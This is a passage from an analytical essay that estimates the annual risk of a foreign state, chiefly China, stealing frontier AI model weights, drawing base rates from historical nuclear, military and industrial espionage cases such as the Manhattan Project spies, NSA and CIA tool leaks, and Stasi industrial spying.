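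It is also hard to know how large the gap would be without theft. Half a year might be what China's own researchers can manage with distillation, or the gap might have been a year without stolen help. Outsiders can't measure the gap well in hacking, the field where a secret theft would be most useful. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* found that, by most assessments, China either already has models with similar hacking abilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. That range is so wide that a theft could go unnoticed.

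A Chinese model that suddenly matched an American model available only to a small group would be stronger evidence of theft, because distillation could not easily explain the match. Nobody has publicly identified such a case, but outsiders would be less likely to see one if China guarded the model closely.

Suppose a state that stole a model had a one-in-three chance of visibly closing the gap, and that the gap would certainly have persisted without a theft. The gap's persistence then lowers the probability of a past theft from 26% to 19%. If the chance of visibly closing it were only one in ten, the probability would fall to 24%. The smaller reduction is probably closer to the truth, because a state careful enough to keep a theft out of the news would also be careful about how it used the model, so the lack of news and the lasting gap are partly the same evidence. Someone who began at 30%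 should end up between 20% and 25%.

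## What nuclear and military espionage suggests

The leading AI companies have only a few years of history, and a theft from the last year or two could easily still be secret. States have stolen one another's military technology for much longer, and historians can now read some of the files on those thefts. The most useful reference class is secret technical programmes that a rival state badly wanted to penetrate. A programme counts as penetrated here if the rival's spies obtained important technical content while it was still secret.

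### The Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944 and hired about 610,000 in all, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the whole project.

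Historians have identified at least eight people in the project or its Canadian branch who passed information to the Soviet Union.

| Source | Work | Investigators found out | The public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist, Los Alamos | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | About 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist, Los Alamos | 1950 | 1950 |
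| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | 1955 | 2019 |
| George Koval | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge | 1950s | 2007 |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer designing plants for Oak Ridge | Unclear | 2009 |
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist, New York and Chicago | 1944 | 1948 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist, Canada | 1945 | 1946 |

In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, the historian describes a list of leading scientists that Moscow sent to its New York station early in the war. The station, run by the agency later called the KGB, never recruited anyone on the list. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, turned down every known approach. The KGB's American efforts produced almost nothing until 1944.

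Then several sources arrived, partly by luck. The British sent Fuchs, who was already spying for the Soviets in Britain. Hall went looking for a Soviet intelligence contact while on leave in New York. The US Army drafted Greenglass and happened to post him to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him. The Army also drafted Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) had trained in Moscow, and happened to send him to Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium.

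Many of these people were Communists who believed they were helping a wartime ally. Ord notes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better.

Of the eight, only Hiskey lost his access because investigators had caught him. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the FBI and Army intelligence watched him and his Soviet handler. He never stood trial for spying. The Army called up his reserve commission and sent him to a post in rural Canada, because it cared more about stopping the leak than about winning a conviction. A government that found a spy in an AI company might also remove the spy without a trial, and the public would not hear about it.

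The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, credited its security officers with preventing the loss of any substantial amount of information, according to *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). By then, Fuchs had been meeting a Soviet courier in New York for months. The public first learned of a spy at Los Alamos in February 1950, five and a half years after Fuchs arrived there.

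Seborer stayed hidden the longest. An informant led the FBI to him in 1955, but he had already fled to the Soviet bloc, and his name stayed in the files until Klehr and Haynes (2019) published *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. They also explain that Soviet and Russian intelligence invented "Perseus", a supposed fourth spy at Los Alamos, to protect Hall. Ord's list of spies still includes Perseus and omits Seborer. The true total may be higher than eight, since nobody has matched some of the cover names in decoded Soviet cables to a person, and very little has come out of the GRU's archives.

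Germany, by contrast, has no known success against the project, even though American security officers worried most about German spies. They ranked the Soviets fourth, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. German intelligence in the United States was inept, and the FBI controlled the radio through which most of its agents reported. The defences that held against Germany failed against the Soviet Union, which had more sympathisers and better spies and got less attention.

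### What the spies passed on and how much time it saved

The Soviets collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Ord dates their first big success to September 1941, when John Cairncross, a private secretary in the British government, gave them a summary of a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In March 1943, the Soviets learned that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb. In 1945, their sources at Los Alamos, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, supplied the design for implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. The three reported separately, so the Soviets could check their reports against one another.

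Soviet physicists already understood the theory of the atomic bomb. According to Haynes, they mainly learned from espionage which engineering methods worked and which were dead ends, so they spent much less money and labour than the Americans had. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem (Carnegie Corporation, 1995).

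Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviets mostly fall between one and three years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual figure. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, and the historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that they could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. An American estimate from 1946, described in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, also put the Soviet bomb at about 1951. The historian Michael Gordin is less sure that spying saved any time, because the Soviets checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that the data reduced their uncertainty.

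The Soviets also wasted some of what they stole. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says that the British report reached Moscow in autumn 1941 and nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. In August 1945 the Soviets still did not know where they would get enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved them about a year on their first reactor. That is comparable to the low end of the time that espionage saved them. A state that stole an AI model without enough chips would have a similar problem.

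### Warheads, ciphers and aircraft

In 1995 a Chinese man gave the CIA a document containing accurate details of the W88, a compact American warhead carried on submarine missiles. Four years later, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the W88 and six other warheads. In an assessment that Stanford University published the same year, four experts, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that the committee had not established how much design information China had obtained or whether it had used any in a weapon. American intelligence agencies thought that spying had probably helped China, but they could not tell whether China had full blueprints or how much it had learned from open sources and its own research.

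The FBI suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of espionage, but prosecutors never charged him with it. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised for the months he had spent in solitary confinement. But Lee had copied hundreds of megabytes of nuclear weapons software onto portable tapes, and the laboratory did not notice until it investigated him for something else.

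John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviets the keys to the navy's cipher machines in 1967. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The Soviets could read large numbers of secret naval messages for about 17 years, until Walker's former wife reported him and the FBI arrested him in 1985. The navy changed its keys constantly, so Walker's ring had to keep stealing new ones. Someone stealing a model has to get the file out only once, though the model will soon be out of date.

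Between 2008 and 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman working from Canada, told two hackers in China which American companies and engineers to target and which files to take. The hackers said they had taken about 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, on Boeing's C-17 military transport aircraft. They also obtained material on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Su pleaded guilty in 2016. The C-17 had been flying for years, so Boeing was not guarding its files as closely as a new bomb design would be guarded. The C-17 files were also about 120 times smaller than the 8 terabytes Dean assumes for a frontier model, and 15 times smaller than that model after eightfold compression.

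### Hacking tools taken from the NSA and the CIA

The closest match to the theft of model weights is the loss of hacking tools by two American intelligence agencies. Like weights, the tools were digital, valuable and immediately usable. The agencies lost them even though their staff had passed background checks and polygraph tests.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The public still does not know who the group was or how it got the tools. North Korean and Russian hackers used one of them in destructive attacks the following year. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The Chinese group may have captured them when the NSA used them in an attack, without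 breaching the agency. If so, the case resembles distillation more than weight theft, because the NSA exposed the tools by using them.

Also in August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. Agents seized some 50 terabytes of data, enough space for six of Dean's frontier models, though much of it was not secret. Nobody has shown that Martin gave any of it to a foreign state. After another contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked a large archive of NSA documents in 2013, the agency began monitoring staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve risky tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Martin still took home secret documents from 2014.

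The CIA suffered a similar loss in 2016, when Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the agency, copied a large collection of its hacking tools and sent it to WikiLeaks. The CIA did not realise anything was missing until WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017, about a year after the theft. An internal CIA review put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The reviewers admitted that if Schulte had given the material to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not know.

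Martin and Schulte got past some of the best-funded security in the world with amounts of data that could be as large as a frontier model, though neither agency's loss is a confirmed theft by a state. Both cases should worry a company that relies mainly on the size of its model files to protect them.

### Programmes that kept their secrets

Successful secrecy gets less attention than theft, and nobody can be certain that a secret was kept. The American F-117 stealth aircraft is a likely example. A prototype first flew in 1977, and the government did not reveal the aircraft until 1988. No known Soviet spy obtained its design in that time.

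Efforts to keep the B-2 stealth bomber secret had more mixed results. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on it, tried to sell documents to undercover FBI agents he thought were Soviets. Two decades later another of its engineers, Noshir Gowadia, sold China information about hiding an engine's heat. This revealed part of the bomber's design, but the bomber was already in service.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. It lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Academics in the United States discovered it independently and published it from 1976, but GCHQ didn't disclose its own discovery until 1997. There is no sign that the Soviets obtained the British work, although Geoffrey Prime, a GCHQ linguist who worked on other things, was spying for them when it was invented. The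 Soviets also had no reason to ask for an invention they had never heard of, so the long secrecy is weaker evidence of strong defences at GCHQ than it might seem.

The Soviet Union kept some big secrets too. No known Western agent penetrated its atomic bomb project, and its first test, in 1949, surprised the American government. From 1973 it also ran a huge biological weapons programme, and Western governments learned its scale only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. As a closed police state, the Soviet Union could protect secrets in ways that a company in San Francisco cannot.

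The American hydrogen bomb is an intermediate case. Fuchs passed on early ideas for it, and so did Hall from Chicago after the war, according to the Nuclear Museum. But most historians think Soviet physicists worked out the final design themselves.

### Counting the cases

| Programme | Period | Rival | Did the rival's spies penetrate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | Soviet Union | Yes |
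| US Navy cipher keys | 1967–85 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| C-17 aircraft data | 2008–14 | China | Yes |
| W88 warhead | About 1980–95 | China | Doubtful: some details, perhaps no full design |
| US hydrogen bomb | 1946–55 | Soviet Union | Doubtful: early ideas only |
| B-2 bomber | 1981–2005 | Soviet Union, China | Doubtful: part of the design |
| NSA hacking tools | About 2010–16 | Unknown | Doubtful: nobody knows who took them |
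| CIA hacking tools | About 2010–17 | None known | Doubtful: an employee leaked them |
| F-117 aircraft | 1977–88 | Soviet Union | None known |
| British public-key cryptography | 1970–76 | Soviet Union | None known |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1943–49 | US and Britain | None known |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973–89 | US and Britain | None known |

If k of n programmes suffered a theft, a simple estimate of the rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula adds two imaginary programmes, one that suffered a theft and one that did not, which stops a small sample from giving a rate of 0% or 100%. With only the three clear thefts, the rate is 4/14, or 29%. Each doubtful case counted as a theft adds seven percentage points, and counting all five gives 64%. The W88 and the B-2 are the doubtful cases most likely to count as thefts, because spies probably gave China something of value in both. Adding those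 two to the three clear thefts gives 6/14, or 43%.

The periods in the table average about ten years. Over ten years, 43% is equivalent to an annual hazard of about 5%, and the range from 29% to 64% to annual hazards of 3% to 10%.

These rates are probably too high, because thefts make programmes famous. Nobody would list the US Navy's cipher keys as a separate programme if Walker hadn't sold them. Suppose spies penetrate 20 of 100 programmes, and historians write about 15 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 80. Someone counting from history books would find 15 thefts in 25 programmes, or 60%, when the true rate is 20%. Undiscovered thefts bias the rates downward. Anyone compiling this table in 1945 from the Manhattan Project's own history would have counted the project as one that kept its secrets.

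Choosing the cases without regard to their outcomes reduces the bias. Ord points out that all five major powers in the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb. Soviet spies penetrated the American and British projects, and no comparable theft is known from the German, Japanese or Soviet ones. That gives (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43% again. But these projects lasted only about five years, so the annual hazard is about 11%.

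The sample is tiny, and Fuchs spied on both the American and the British projects, so they are hardly separate cases. Still, it suggests that whether spies succeeded depended mostly on which states were trying. Ord finds that the other powers did surprisingly little spying on one another's bomb projects. The Soviets tried hard to spy on the two projects they cared about most and succeeded against both.

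### The assumption that 0.5% of key staff are compromised

In the supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the leading American company's key employees are "compromised", meaning that they are leaking secrets as spies or under coercion. He describes this as roughly the rate among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. If each employee's chance of being compromised is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of 200 is compromised is 1 - 0.995^200, or 63%. For 1,000 employees, it is 99%.

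A rate of 0.5% means five spies among the top thousand, and it is hard to name five. Fuchs certainly belongs in that group, and Hall and Hiskey probably do. Greenglass was a machinist, Seborer a junior technician and Koval a safety officer. Dean does not say whom he counted, and no historian has drawn up a list of the top thousand. Unidentified spies might account for the rest. Other counts give lower rates. Four known spies among some 2,000 people at Los Alamos is 0.2%, and eight among the project's 6,000 to 10,000 scientists is about 0.1%.

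| Share compromised | Basis | At least one among 200 | At least one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Known sources among all scientists | 18% | 63% |
| 0.2% | Known spies at Los Alamos | 33% | 86% |
| 0.5% | Dean's starting assumption | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | Dean's peak, in 2026 | 87% | Over 99% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a company with 1,000 key employees still has a 63% chance of having at least one spy. The choice of rate matters much more for a group of 200. The security workshop's estimate of 51% for a group that size falls between the results for rates of 0.2% and 0.5%.

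Spies also tend to come in clusters. Rosenberg recruited both McNutt and Greenglass, and Walker recruited members of his family. For a given number of spies, clustering leaves more organisations with none, so treating employees as independent overestimates the chance that an organisation has at least one spy.

Dean raises the rate to 1% in 2026, when he expects about 2,000 people to have access to the company's most important secrets. That would mean about 20 people leaking secrets from a single company. He bases the increase on growing national security interest in AI, not on any historical case, and the 1% rate is the least well supported figure in the table.

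### From a spy on the staff to a stolen model

Dean uses the 0.5% to estimate leaks of algorithmic secrets, not weight theft. What the Soviets got from the Manhattan Project was much closer to algorithmic secrets than to weights. They obtained thousands of pages about how to build a bomb, but never took a bomb or enough plutonium to make one. Nunn May gave them samples of uranium, but far too little for a weapon.

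If one compromised employee in four can reach a copy of the weights and one in five of those gets it out, each compromised employee has a 5% chance of stealing the model. In a company with 1,000 key employees, the chance of a theft is about 10% if 0.2% of them are compromised and 22% if 0.5% are. If those chances cover three years, the annual hazard is between 3% and 8%. The one in four and the one in five are guesses, and both should fall if companies adopt the restricted access that Brundage recommends. Hackers working without an insider would add to the risk.

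Unlike the programmes in the table, an AI company employs mostly civilians without security clearances. That makes it easier to plant or recruit someone, though clearances did not stop Walker, Martin or Schulte. Nobody knows how many spies clearances did keep out, but Wellerstein notes that the Manhattan Project rejected a huge number of job applicants at its two main production sites. China lacks the worldwide following that the Soviet Union had among scientists in the 1940s, so it would have to rely more on money, patriotism and pressure on relatives.

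A model's weights are easier to steal than a bomb but harder to steal than an idea, so the CIA's loss of a set of files is a better guide to the risk of theft than any espionage case from Los Alamos.

If transformative AI is two to five years away, a state also has much less time than the programmes in the table, which lasted ten years on average. A constant annual hazard also does not account for the time a spy agency needs to get started. The KGB already had a network in the United States when it began pursuing the bomb in 1941, but it did not have a source inside Los Alamos until 1944. If China began a serious effort to steal weights only recently, the annual hazard may be low at first and then rise quickly once China has people in place.

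The historical counts give a hazard of roughly 3% to 11% a year for the loss of important secrets. Thefts of complete, immediately usable secrets are rarer. Only the implosion design and Walker's cipher keys clearly qualify, which gives 3/14, or 21%, and a hazard of about 2% a year. That is probably too low for AI companies, because a model is easier to copy than most of the secrets in the table and the companies are less well guarded than most of the programmes. If China wants a model as badly as these rivals wanted their targets, 5% to 10% a year is a reasonable estimate. This is about half of what the published forecasts imply, and it gives a 10% to 19% chance of theft within two years and 23% to 41% within five.

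## What industrial espionage suggests

A leading AI company is a private business whose employees change jobs often and whose customers use its product every day. In those respects it resembles a maker of jet engines or memory chips more than a secret weapons programme. China has spied on such manufacturers for decades, and several organisations have counted the cases. The counts leave little doubt that the spying is widespread, but estimating a rate for a single firm from them requires several assumptions.

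### Counts of Chinese espionage

The Washington research institute CSIS lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and early 2023. It excluded smuggling, spying on American firms in China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies accusing Chinese ones of stealing intellectual property. In the cases where CSIS could identify the spy and the aim, the spies sought commercial technology 54% of the time and used hacking 46% of the time. Employees of the Chinese military or government took part directly in 49% of these cases. Private Chinese citizens were responsible for another 41%, which leaves much of the spying without clear state direction.

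That is roughly five commercial cases a year, but one entry on the list can cover many victims. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers, whom it linked to China, had broken into its network and those of more than 30 other American companies. CSIS counts this campaign, known as Operation Aurora, as one incident. The hackers were after technology, activists' email accounts and Google's password-management system.

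Another single entry covers the hackers described in Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Mandiant, an American security company, traced the group to Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army and linked it to 141 victims since 2006, or about 20 a year. Mandiant knew of more than 20 Chinese hacking groups. The victims of this one included firms in four of the seven industries that China's five-year plan called strategic. The hackers stayed in a victim's network for about a year on average and took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. Dean assumes that a frontier model is 8 terabytes, so this was most of a model's size.

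Other entries inflate the count. Ji Chaoqun, who gathered information on engineers for Chinese intelligence, appears twice on the list, once in 2018 and again in 2022, when a jury convicted him. The list also includes the spy balloon that the United States shot down in 2023.

The FBI's figures are much larger. In January 2022 its director, Christopher Wray, said that more than 2,000 of its investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. He also said that the FBI opened a new case against Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours, which would be about 730 a year. House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeats both of Wray's figures. But an investigation can end without finding a theft, and some of these cases presumably had nothing to do with company secrets.

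### The firms missing from the lists

Five commercial cases a year would be an annual rate of 0.1% per firm if 5,000 American firms had technology that China wanted, and 5% if only 100 did. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows which firms it wanted to steal from, so we can't tell from the lists alone which rate is closer to the truth.

The lists consist mostly of successful thefts and arrests. They leave out companies that China never targeted and most companies that kept hackers out, since those seldom announce it. The published cases alone therefore make it look as if theft nearly always succeeds. The lists also omit thefts that nobody noticed, which biases the count in the other direction. Some firms were victims more than once, so the number of firms that lost something is smaller than the number of thefts. CSIS, for example, lists three separate cases involving DuPont between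 2009 and 2013, over display materials, a white pigment and seeds.

One source, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), describes break-ins that did not clearly end in theft. It lists intrusions by suspected Chinese groups at about 13 companies in late 2015 and the first half of 2016. FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, saw hackers gather or package technical files at three of them, but it did not report a completed transfer of such files from any. Four of the victims made computer chips or chemicals for producing them, and FireEye saw no data theft at those four.

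These companies may have been unusually lucky, because FireEye was watching their networks and could interrupt the hackers. One of the groups had also broken into a chip firm in 2012 and targeted a key researcher's computer, so the later break-ins may have been preparation for theft. Still, a count of intrusions overstates the number of thefts, perhaps by a lot.

### Chips, lithography, jet engines and wind power

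A better estimate starts from a list of firms instead of a list of thefts. The Chinese government named a set of strategic industries in 2010 and another in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015. Chips, aircraft and new energy were among them. Three leading firms in each of four technologies give a class of 12:

- Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix in memory chips
- ASML, Nikon and Canon in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips
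- General Electric (GE), Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce in jet engines
- AMSC, Siemens and Vestas in wind power

Four of these firms have especially well-documented cases.

| Company | What the thief wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AMSC | Control software for wind turbines | In 2011 the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel got the source code from an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. |
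| Micron | Methods for making memory chips | Former staff took files to the Taiwanese firm UMC, which was developing chips with Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. |
| ASML | Lithography software | Former employees in California took secrets to XTAL, a start-up with Chinese links. A jury found against XTAL in 2018, but ASML rejected the idea that a state was behind the theft. |
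| GE Aviation | Designs for jet-engine fan blades | Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to recruit an engineer. The FBI stopped him in 2018, and a jury convicted him in 2021. |

Xu's operation shows that an attempt can fail late. He arranged for the engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university in 2017 and then asked him for technical files. The FBI found out and had the engineer pretend to cooperate, and police arrested Xu when he travelled to Belgium to meet him. In the other three cases the thieves were current or former employees, which fits the view in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) that insiders remain the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage.

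Other firms in the class also lost secrets. According to CSIS, another GE engineer conspired to steal trade secrets for China's benefit, and an employee of the research centre owned by Pratt & Whitney's parent company took files after a Chinese state institute recruited him. American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese internet security firm with hacking Siemens. South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung and SK Hynix employees over memory-chip secrets that Chinese companies wanted.

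Eight of the 12 firms lost important secrets between 2010 and 2024, if the charges over Siemens are true. Few lost anything as complete as a working AI model. AMSC did, since Sinovel ran the stolen software in its turbines. Micron arguably lost enough to help a rival make its chips, though the rival still needed a factory and people who could run it.

If one firm in 12 suffers a theft in 15 years, the annual hazard per firm is 1 - (11/12)^(1/15), or about 0.6%. The table doubles each hazard, assuming that half of such thefts eventually become public. That share is higher than the one assumed for AI companies because most of these thefts have had many years to come out. The last column gives the chance that at least one of four firms suffers a theft in a given year, if their risks are independent.

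| What counts as a theft | Firms affected | Known hazard per firm | With secret thefts | Any of four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable technology (AMSC) | 1 of 12 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| The same, counting Micron | 2 of 12 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Any important secret | 8 of 12 | 7% | 14% | 46% |

The bottom row suggests that at least one leading AI company loses important secrets in almost half of all years, which fits the evidence that China has already obtained some. The annual probability of losing something as complete as a model is only 5% to 9%.

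Even that may be too high, because the four technologies are in the table for their famous cases. If another dozen leaders in other priority industries had lost nothing usable, the 5% to 9% would fall to between 2% and 5%. The chance of at least one theft would also be lower if the risks depend on a shared cause, such as one Chinese decision to pursue AI. Some of the thieves wanted to get rich or start a business, which does not make them agents of a state. On the other hand, a frontier model is probably a more valuable target than turbine software.

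### The 2015 agreement

Using a rate from past cases also assumes that China will keep trying about as hard as before. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly help others do so. Chinese hacking of companies had already fallen far below its peak by then, so the agreement is a useful test of how quickly the number of attempts can change.

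FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), the monthly figure peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and was down to 10 at the start of September 2015, before the two presidents made their agreement. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives fewer than five for May 2016. About nine-tenths of the fall therefore came before the agreement.

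The timing does not rule out American pressure as a cause. The Justice Department had indicted five PLA officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration was openly preparing sanctions. FireEye thinks China may also have briefly reduced its hacking because of the visit, to avoid embarrassment.

The other main explanation is that Xi was taking control of the army. Some PLA units had apparently been hacking companies for money on the side. According to the indictment, one state-owned firm had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, a security specialist at CSIS, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. If that is right, much of the hacking that stopped was never a priority for China's leaders, and the fact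 that it stopped is weak evidence of whether they would give up something they wanted badly.

Part of the fall may also have been an illusion, if Chinese hackers became more selective and harder to detect. Security analysts quoted in The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* thought China had moved its commercial spying from the army to its civilian intelligence agency. A critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor objected that FireEye had drawn its conclusion from a small sample.

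But there are good reasons to think the decline was at least partly real. The heads of the NSA and the CIA both said in 2016 that they were seeing less Chinese hacking. FireEye also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. It cut about a tenth of its staff that August, and its executives blamed the decline for the cuts.

Accounts differ on what followed the agreement. CSIS's count of reported incidents fell sharply but was back up within a year. In April 2018, though, CNAS (2018), another Washington research institute, found fairly little evidence of hacking that plainly broke the terms. Both could be right, because the CSIS list includes human spies and military targets, which the agreement did not cover. By late 2018, during a trade war, the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March (FreightWaves' *USTR*).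 That December, the United States and four allies accused China of a 12-year campaign against companies in 12 countries. Lohn, who remembers the optimism of 2015, said in April 2026 that he now hears less hope of Chinese restraint.

So the number of attempts can fall by more than half in two years and then recover, which a forecast with a constant hazard will miss. A similar agreement on AI might help less than the FireEye numbers suggest, because the chip industry was still a target when Chinese hacking was at its lowest. The 2015 terms would also leave large gaps, because they covered only hacking for commercial advantage and did not forbid bribing an employee or stealing a model for military use.

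If the chance of theft is 5% a year, it is 23% over five years. An agreement that halved the annual chance for two of those years would lower the five-year chance to 18%. To make a large difference, an agreement would have to last for most of the period or come just before a serious attempt.

### What East Germany gained

How hard a state tries to steal a model presumably depends on what it expects to gain. The best measurement of the gains from industrial espionage comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of what its informants in the West delivered. Most of the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry.

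*Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), uses records of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied to the Stasi between 1968 and 1989. The two economists used the Stasi's keywords for each piece to assign it to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. Computers and electronics received by far the most, with about 100,000 pieces.

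For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson estimated total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much the sector produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information, relative to their output, caught up faster with West Germany over the next three years. In simplified form, the equation is

change in log TFP gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + effects of patents, the starting gap, the sector and the year

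A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap. In the preferred version, ρ is -0.049. The flow of information typically differed between sectors and years by 1.4 items per million euros of output. A difference of that size narrowed the gap by roughly 7% over three years (1.4 × 0.049 ≈ 0.069).

The Stasi might have sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by counting only what came from informants who were already in place in 1970, and separately by using sudden losses of informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked whether East German spying changed West Germany's productivity relative to other rich countries and, as expected, found no effect.

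"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put West German productivity 189% above East Germany's in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, which implies a relative productivity only about 2% lower. The direction of the result looks solid, but the sixfold change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact size. The study also covers only 16 sectors and measures their productivity using reconstructed statistics from a planned economy.

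Two detailed findings matter more for AI than the average does. A few high-quality items produced most of the gains, and the gains were largest in sectors already close to the West German level. Lohn puts Chinese AI models about half a year behind American ones, so China is much closer to the leaders than most East German industries were. Frontier model weights would also be among the highest-quality items a spy could deliver.

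The study is less informative about how likely a theft is to succeed, because its database records what informants delivered but not what they failed to get. It does show how long one request took to produce results. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants began delivering relevant technology 18 months later, in May 1988, even though the Stasi already had a large network in the West. If China takes as long to obtain a particular model, the model will be out of date when it arrives.

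Spying also had a downside for East Germany, because sectors that received more stolen information did less research of their own, as measured by patents. And spying was not enough for East Germany to catch up. In electronics, where the Stasi tried hardest, East German productivity was still less than a fifth of West Germany's in 1989. Without spying, it would have been about 15% of West Germany's level, according to the working paper.

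### Stolen designs and tacit knowledge

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that stolen designs often disappoint because advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's best. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, even though its hackers had got into some 50 terabytes of data that included the fighters' designs.

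A state that steals a design still lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through experience and never fully write down. This knowledge is spread over thousands of engineers and technicians, so hiring or kidnapping one of them would not be enough. Mauro Gilli said in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), that stolen designs may be out of date, lack necessary details or leave out how to produce a material. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole can ruin an engine. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

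The pair report that engineers largely agreed with their argument, while political scientists most often objected that a determined state will eventually succeed. Both groups were partly right. China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, but that took decades. A delay that long would make a stolen secret worthless in a race to transformative AI.

Lithography is a similar case. Lohn says that building an extreme ultraviolet machine, the kind that prints the most advanced chips, is hard even with stolen designs, and that keeping one running takes decades of experience. These difficulties are one reason stealing a few files from a firm like ASML has not ended China's dependence on foreign machines. China has reportedly tried to get the necessary experience by recruiting former ASML engineers.

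A lack of tacit knowledge is mostly not a barrier to using stolen model weights. A thief who steals a jet-engine design still needs the skill to build the engine, whereas weights are the finished product. The developer's engineers used a great deal of tacit knowledge to train the model, but whatever that knowledge contributed to the model's abilities is already in the weights. A thief who copies them exactly does not have to repeat that work and can make more copies at almost no cost.

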